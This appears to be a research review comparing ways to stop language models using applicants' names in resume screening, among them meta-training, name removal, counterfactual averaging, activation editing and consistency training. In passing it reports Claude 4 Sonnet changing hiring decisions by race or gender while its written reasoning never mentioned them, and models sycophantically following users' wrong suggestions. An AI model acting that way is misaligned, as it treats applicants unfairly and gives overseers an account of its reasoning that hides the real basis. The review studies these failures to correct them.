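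Names usually produced little difference between groups in these tests, so a small difference after training might not show that the training worked. The researcher should first check that the untrained model can tell the groups apart by name and treats them differently, then test several cues and report the results for each separately. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) adds an award or a role in an organisation that hints at the applicant's group. Such a cue would be a good held-out feature for a model trained only on names.

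### Can the model still do its job?

A model can seem fair because it has stopped distinguishing between people. When Young and Matthews told Gemini 3 Flash to reason step by step, the imbalance between flips against women and flips against men disappeared (the ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.00). But the model now put 93 percent of patients in the most urgent category, and its agreement with human ratings fell from 0.598 to 0.006, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

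The researcher therefore also needs pairs of applicants in which one is clearly better qualified. Choosing the better applicant is a different skill from being consistent. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), the language models that chose best still reversed many of their decisions when the same qualifications were presented differently.

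Other tests should use tasks in which the name matters, such as the question about who lost the keys. The model should get credit only if it answers correctly both before and after the names are swapped. Yang, Levy and colleagues ran a similar check by changing a patient's gender and asking "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87 percent of cases for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 96 percent for one with 70 billion, which confirmed that their method could detect a large effect. But such questions are easy, and a model might pass them even after losing finer knowledge, such as how to pronounce a name.

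Researchers should also test general ability. In the *SpuriVerse* experiment with misleading pictures, Yang and colleagues found that the training made their model worse at ordinary questions. In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024), Lamb, Davies and colleagues trained models to use or ignore features named in an instruction, then checked whether the models could still follow other instructions and answer questions without examples. Tests of meta-training should include ordinary in-context learning tasks that contain no names.

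### Which models should the researcher compare?

Even if the trained model does well on every test, the design of the training sets may not be the reason. Any extra training on CVs might have helped. In the experiment that trained GPT-3.5 to resist a user's suggestions, extra training on the model's own ordinary answers produced more than half of the improvement on the black-square test. Three comparison models would separate the possible causes:

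| Comparison model | How the developer trains it | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | No further training | Whether the training as a whole had an effect |
| Ordinarily finetuned | On the same CVs, labels and names, but one CV at a time | Whether training on sets of examples helped |
| Meta-trained on unbalanced sets | On the same CVs in sets where names usually match the labels, including the query's | Whether the design of the sets helped |

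The models being compared should all start from the same pretrained model, and those that are trained further should get the same amount of training. Harutyunyan and colleagues made this kind of comparison in the bird experiment by also training transformers in the ordinary way. For the unbalanced sets, the developer could follow *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), which compares training data where 10 percent of examples contain a spurious pattern with data where 90 percent do.

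The full method has to do better than all three models. Beating the third isn't enough, since its training rewards it for following names, and a method that changed nothing would probably beat it too. A further model trained only on balanced sets would show whether the misleading sets and contrast tasks add anything.

Running so many tests makes false positives likely. If the training had no effect at all, twenty independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive 64 percent of the time. The researcher should choose one main measure in advance and correct the results on the others for the number of tests. The best main measure is probably accuracy on misleading queries with new names and new tasks, because that is closest to what the training is meant to improve.

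### Which feature does the model learn most easily?

The tests so far measure which feature a model uses when it answers. The feature-strength experiments described earlier measure which of two features a model learns when its training data don't distinguish between them. The researchers used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to compare, in pairs, 37 features of text, including its language, its formality and whether it contains a lie.

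A single rating for each feature, like a chess player's, predicted most of the results. When the researchers calculated the ratings without one pair, the higher-rated feature in that pair won 92.4 percent of the time. Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. The features don't seem to have included the group that a person's name suggests.

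To measure the influence of names, a researcher could finetune a model on qualified applicants from group A and unqualified ones from group B, then test it on qualified applicants from group B and unqualified ones from group A. If the log-odds favoured the answer suggested by the name by 1.5 for the qualified test applicants and 0.5 for the unqualified ones, the average would be 1.0, meaning that names outweighed qualifications. If the same measurement on a meta-trained model gave −1.0, the model would have become less likely to learn a link between names and hiring decisions from an employer's biased files.

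The researcher should also repeat the measurement with the groups reversed, because changing how the features were paired sometimes changed which one the model learned. A model that learned mood from texts that were either confident and happy or hesitant and sad learned confidence when the texts were confident and sad or hesitant and happy. Feature strength also depends on the instruction, since telling the model which feature to use usually moved its answers towards that feature. The method relies on finetuning, so it doesn't directly show which feature a model would pick up from context examples. The researchers thought that at least one of their many conclusions was probably wrong, although they were fairly confident in the overall picture.

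### What can a probe show?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a feature from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. If h is the list of activations at one point in the model, the probe calculates

score = w · h + b,

where the researcher fits w and b on examples with known answers. A positive score might mean group A and a negative one group B. If the probe works on names that it was not fitted on, the activations contain information about the group in a form that is easy to read.

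A probe that finds information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. RoBERTa's activations still revealed the exclamation marks after balanced training, although its answers hardly depended on them. Similarly, *Beyond the Name* found that models could still infer much about applicants' backgrounds from the text of CVs after identifying fields were removed, but it found no detectable effect on how they screened applicants. A model that has also trained on contrast tasks needs to keep information about names, so a successful probe may even be a good sign.

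A probe placed at the name itself will almost certainly find the group, because the model has just processed the name. A probe at the last position before the answer is more informative, because that is where the model predicts the label. In the feature-strength experiments, telling finetuned models which feature to use changed their answers but hardly changed what a probe found in the passage.

A linear probe may miss information about the group that the model stores in a more complicated form. It may also succeed by detecting something correlated with the group, such as the length of the names. Yang, Levy and colleagues point out that methods for interpreting models can produce plausible results even on networks with random weights. The researcher should therefore fit the same probe to an untrained network, and to the real model with the group labels shuffled.

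To find out whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the answer. One way is to remove the part of h that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w.

If removing the direction eliminates the difference in how the model treats Beth and Anna, while removing a random direction does not, the model was probably using information in that direction. The direction may also carry other information, so the researcher has to check that the model can still tell a qualified applicant from an unqualified one.

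## How does it compare with other ways of making a model ignore a feature?

Instead of meta-training a model, an employer who worries about names can remove them, tell the model to ignore them, choose the context examples more carefully, or average the model's answers over several names. Someone with access to the model's internals can also edit its activations or finetune it in other ways. Nobody seems to have directly compared any of these methods with meta-training, so the comparison has to rely on separate experiments with different models and tasks.

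### Taking the feature out of the input

The easiest remedy is to replace every name in the prompt with "the applicant". This removes both the false pattern from the six context examples and the name from Beth's CV. If names sit in their own field, a short program can make the replacement. However, proxies stay in the text, and the model can no longer do anything that requires the name.

Free text is harder because some mentions of a person's group matter to the answer. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system for requests in which users mention who they are. For example, a user might write that they are in high school and then ask about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males. A small program finds words about age, race, religion, gender, education and work. A language model then judges whether removing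 each one would change the information needed for the answer. In this case, it should delete the mention of high school and keep "Jewish males". The system then rewrites the question, and the model answers the new version.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 18 identities and measured the average distance between each identity's score and the mean of all 18. For Llama 3.3 70B on questions about common misconceptions, this distance fell from 0.89 to 0.15 percentage points. Across all models and four tests, it fell by 77 percent on average. They also report a 45 percent reduction compared with instructing the model to disregard identity, although their individual results imply a reduction closer to two thirds. Llama's scores stayed about as high as on questions that mentioned no identity.

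In a manual check of 500 rewritten questions, 98.8 percent agreed with human judgement. In one of the mistakes, the system removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. The relevance check judges which details matter in a separate, visible step, while contrast tasks would teach a model to do this within a single answer. But the experiments covered only explicit statements about the user, and a first name on somebody else's CV is a subtler cue. The system would also need at least two extra model calls for each request.

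### Telling the model to ignore it

Adding an instruction takes almost no effort and can be used with any model, but the results are inconsistent. In the same experiments, an instruction not to use the user's identity reduced disparities by 73 percent on a test of general knowledge but increased them by 32 percent on a test of refusing harmful requests. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* tested instructions such as "Ignore sex completely when making predictions" on four models that predicted people's incomes from census data. No instruction made the predictions more equal for every model.

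Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that an instruction against bias can work in a simple test and fail in a realistic one. They gave models real CVs with names that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and one of four such instructions. With a short, plain prompt, interview rates hardly differed between groups. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 percentage points to 11 in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points.

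The gaps, averaged over the four instructions, reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the talk of diversity in the company descriptions caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. Having the commercial models reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10 percent of candidates. On 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's group changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gaps in the newer models they tested, but their set-up was different.

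Finetuning can make a model follow such instructions more reliably. In Lamb and colleagues' Focus Instruction Tuning, each training prompt contains an input and usually an instruction to focus on one feature, ignore another, or both. The target is the correct label if the instruction is to ignore the name, and the label that the name suggests if the instruction is to focus on it. This closely resembles a contrast task, except that the cue comes from an instruction instead of context examples.

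In one test of Focus Instruction Tuning, researchers planted the word "Pineapple" or "Bayesian" in reviews, so that one word suggested a negative label and the other a positive one. When told to ignore the words, Mistral 7B was 95.4 percent accurate after this training and 95.1 percent accurate after ordinary finetuning on the correct labels. When told to go by the planted word instead, it did so 99.9 percent of the time after Focus Instruction Tuning and 44.5 percent of the time after ordinary finetuning. Finetuning on balanced data may therefore be enough for a developer who only ever wants the model to ignore a feature. Focus Instruction Tuning is useful when the same model sometimes has to use the feature.

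It also worked on features that were absent from training. On questions about social stereotypes, Lamb and colleagues trained models on six kinds of bias, and the models followed instructions about three other kinds roughly as well. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by no more than 0.8 percentage points. However, the user still has to name the feature. An employer who hasn't noticed that all the rejected applicants have names beginning with B will not think to tell the model to ignore initials.

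### Choosing the context examples

Whoever writes the prompt also controls the in-context examples, so they can balance the names within each label. This takes no extra computation when the model runs, but it doesn't change the associations the model has already learned.

*Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* goes further and uses the examples to counteract the model's existing tendencies. For each query, the method finds the most similar past cases among people of the same sex and labels them with the model's own predictions. It then varies the share of positive labels separately for women and men. The researchers tried all 36 combinations of six shares for each sex and picked the most accurate of those that gave women and men nearly equal rates of positive predictions.

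The researchers measured equality by dividing the lower group's rate of positive predictions by the higher group's, so 1 means equal rates. When Mistral 7B predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, the ratio rose from 0.36 to 0.93, while accuracy fell from 83 to 80 percent. An instruction refined automatically over 100 rounds raised the ratio only to 0.55. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test data itself to check which combinations were fair.

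More importantly, the method doesn't make the model ignore sex. It looks up each person's sex and shows the model different examples for women and for men, so changing only the sex on a record could change the examples and therefore the prediction. The method can also make error rates less equal while making the rates of positive predictions more equal. On a second income dataset, the ratio for positive predictions rose from 0.86 to 0.99, but a similar ratio for error rates fell from 0.89 to 0.59. An employer who wants equal interview rates might choose this method, but one who wants Beth and Anna to get the same answer would do better to balance the examples.

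### Averaging over several names

The employer can also run Beth's CV once with the name Beth and once with the name Anna, then average the two probabilities, so that both applicants get the same result. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) works out when such an average is also correct.

Suppose an applicant's qualifications justify a 60 percent probability of being qualified, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the data the model learned from, seven in eight qualified applicants had group A names and seven in eight unqualified ones had group B names, with equal numbers of each label. If names and qualifications are otherwise unrelated, the model will multiply the odds by 7 for Anna and divide them by 7 for Beth:

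Anna: odds of 10.5 to 1, or 91.3%

Beth: odds of 0.214 to 1, or 17.6%

Plain average: 54.5%

The average no longer depends on the name, but it is too close to 50 percent. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a plain average still ranks applicants in the right order. That is enough to draw up a shortlist, but an employer with a fixed threshold of 58 percent would wrongly reject this applicant.

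The right weights are the shares of each group among people with the same qualifications in the training data. Here they are 57.5 percent for group A and 42.5 percent for group B, and

0.575 × 91.3% + 0.425 × 17.6% = 60%.

Users rarely have the training data, so the method estimates the weights from the probability the model assigns to each version of the text. If checks suggest that the estimate is unreliable, the method uses an unweighted average.

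To test this, Matton and colleagues finetuned six open models, with 1.5 to 12 billion weights, to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. In the training data, 95 percent of the attorneys were men and 95 percent of the paralegals were women, and the test data reversed these proportions. Claude Opus wrote a male and a female version of each test biography. The finetuned models correctly ranked a random attorney and a random paralegal only 27.1 percent of the time. Averaging over the two versions raised this to 93.0 percent, compared with 93.8 percent for models finetuned on balanced data.

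The models also graded mathematics solutions to which a user had added a misleading opinion. After one kind of finetuning, averaging did slightly better than balanced data (72.5 against 68.8 percent), but after another it did worse (67.6 against 79.1 percent). Models with no finetuning improved much less on the biographies, from 76.2 to 79.2 percent, partly because gender had misled them less to begin with.

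None of these prompts contained in-context examples. Averaging should cancel the direct effect of the query's name, whether it comes from the weights or from the prompt, but it cannot make the model use the qualifications. If the employer's six examples have taught a model to predict from names alone, it might give Anna 7/8 and Beth 1/8. Averaging over the two names would then give every applicant 1/2, regardless of experience, so the employer would have to fix the examples too.

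The method also needs a list of the feature's possible values, and it requires one edited text and one model call for each value. Two groups of names double the number of calls, and four ethnic groups combined with two genders multiply it by eight.

### Editing the activations

With access to the model's activations, a developer can interfere with what the model represents about a person. Karvonen and Marks took artificial decision prompts that mentioned people from different groups and calculated the model's average activations for each group. The difference between two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u in each layer. While the model reads a CV, the software changes the activations v at every token to

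v′ = v − (v · u − b) u,

where u has length 1 and b is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. The text then looks neither male nor female as far as this direction is concerned. They made the same correction for race. In early trials, they had removed the whole component along u instead of moving it to the midpoint, and some Gemma 3 models stopped giving usable answers.

The edits reduced the gaps in the realistic hiring prompts to below 1 percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all. The four open models accepted about as many applicants as before in prompts that had shown no bias. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B.

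The edits also reduced bias from a proxy for race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and added membership of an alumni group, either from a historically Black university such as Howard or from a mainly White one such as Georgetown. The models favoured the CVs that mentioned a historically Black university, and the edits greatly reduced this preference, although the directions came from a different set of prompts. Deleting names could not have reduced it, because these CVs had no names. However, Karvonen and Marks report that *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, which edited smaller models in a different way, removed only about half of the bias, and that its edits carried over poorly between prompt templates.

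To edit out a feature, someone has to identify its direction in the model's activations, and the published hiring results cover only two races and two genders. If the names in the employer's prompt differed only in their initials, an edit for race or gender wouldn't remove the pattern. But a developer can turn the edits on for hiring and off for a task that needs the information. Finetuning allows this only if it teaches the model when to use the feature, as Focus Instruction Tuning does.

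### Training the model to be consistent

Consistency training is the method most similar to meta-training. The developer finetunes a model to give the same answer when the irrelevant feature is present as it gave when the feature was absent, for instance to rate a CV with a name the same as it rated that CV without one. When Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 this way to resist a user's suggestions, the influence of such suggestions on new tasks fell by 86 percent, and the influence of eight other cues fell by 37 percent on average.

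One of those cues resembles the employer's prompt more closely than the black square does. The model had to judge whether a bet had been worth making, given the odds. In all the context examples, good bets won and bad bets lost, but in the query the outcome was misleading. Like a name, the outcome is part of the case itself, and it matches every label in the prompt. Before training, this pattern raised the rate of wrong answers by 34 percentage points. After training, the increase was 25 points, compared with 33 in a model given the same amount of ordinary training. Training on users' suggestions therefore somewhat reduced the effect of an accidental pattern in the examples, but most of the effect remained.

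Varied wording helped here too. Chua and colleagues worded the suggestion in 64 slightly different ways, and the average reduction for the other cues was 37 percent, compared with 20 percent when they used only one wording. Varying how names appear would probably also help a developer who trains a model to ignore them.

Later experiments used newer models but kept to similar problems. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared training on the model's answers with training on its activations, which pushes the activations for the altered prompt towards those for the original one. They measured how often models resisted a user's wrong suggestion:

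| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Irpan and colleagues found that the source of the target answers mattered a lot. Finetuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers written by the much older GPT-3.5 lowered its accuracy on a knowledge test from 90.3 to 66.4 percent, while finetuning it on its own answers lowered it only to 89.1 percent. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the comparison to four methods and five models, again testing them on users' suggestions and attempts to get round a model's safety training.

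Consistency training needs no correct labels, whereas meta-training needs one for every CV. However, consistency training can only teach a model to repeat what it already does. If the model underrates an applicant because of her postcode, it will learn to underrate her just as much when her name is present. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that such training can make existing misbehaviour worse.

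### Where would meta-training add something?

The methods differ most in what somebody has to know beforehand:

| Method | Must the feature be known in advance? | Does it change the weights? | Cost in use | Reach to new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or neutralising terms | Yes, at least the kind of term | No | Very low for a name field, several model calls for free text | Wide, if the terms are explicit |
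| Instruction to ignore | Yes, the user must name it | No | Almost none | Any task, but unreliable |
| Focus Instruction Tuning | Yes, the user must name it | Yes | Almost none | Worked for new features within one kind of question |
| Fair selection of examples | Yes, including each person's group | No | Longer prompts | Needs a new search for each task |
| Averaging over edited inputs | Yes, with all its values | No | One edit and one model call per value | Any task where an edit leaves the right answer unchanged |
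| Editing activations | Yes | No, but it needs access to activations | Very low | Worked from artificial decisions to real CVs |
| Consistency training | For training, yes | Yes | None | Strong for the trained cue, partial for others |
| Meta-training | For training, yes | Yes | None beyond the examples already in the prompt | Untested for names |

The employer in the bookkeeping example can solve most of the problem more simply by deleting the names from the examples and the query, since they are easy to find and irrelevant to the task. If the names have to stay, the employer can balance them within each label and average the results over two versions of the query. This addresses bias from both the prompt and the weights, but it requires a second model call. For race and gender in an open model, there is better direct evidence for editing the activations than for any kind of finetuning described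 here, and editing them also reduced the effect of one proxy.

Meta-training makes more sense for a company whose model serves thousands of users who write their own prompts. Most of them will supply a handful of examples and never check what else lines up with the labels, which could be a name in one prompt, the length of the text in another and a home town in a third. Every method applied at the time of use requires someone to identify that feature first. A model trained to ignore such patterns would protect users who hadn't noticed them, and the company would pay for the training only once. But this advantage depends on transfer to features outside the training data, which occurred in the bird experiment for weak background signals but not for strong ones. If the model learns to ignore only names, deleting them costs less.

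Meta-training could also help when the model should use a name for one part of a prompt and ignore it for another. For example, an employer might ask the model to assess Beth and then write her a letter. Deleting her name would prevent the model from addressing the letter to her, and editing the activations might make it address her incorrectly. Two separate prompts would also work, but they would be less convenient.

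Some of these methods could improve meta-training, although nobody seems to have tried combining them. Consistency training could supply targets without labels. The developer would record the model's answer to a query after a balanced set of examples, then train it to give the same answer after a misleading set. Averaging the recorded answers over several names would keep the model's existing bias against the name in the query out of the targets. The instructions from Focus Instruction Tuning could serve as contrast tasks, so that a user who knows which feature matters can still specify it.

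Other combinations are possible once the trained model is in use. An employer could delete the names and rely on the trained model to ignore accidental patterns in what remains, such as the length of the CVs. The company could also run name swap tests on a small sample of requests. This takes far less computation than averaging every request, and it would reveal prompts on which the training had failed.
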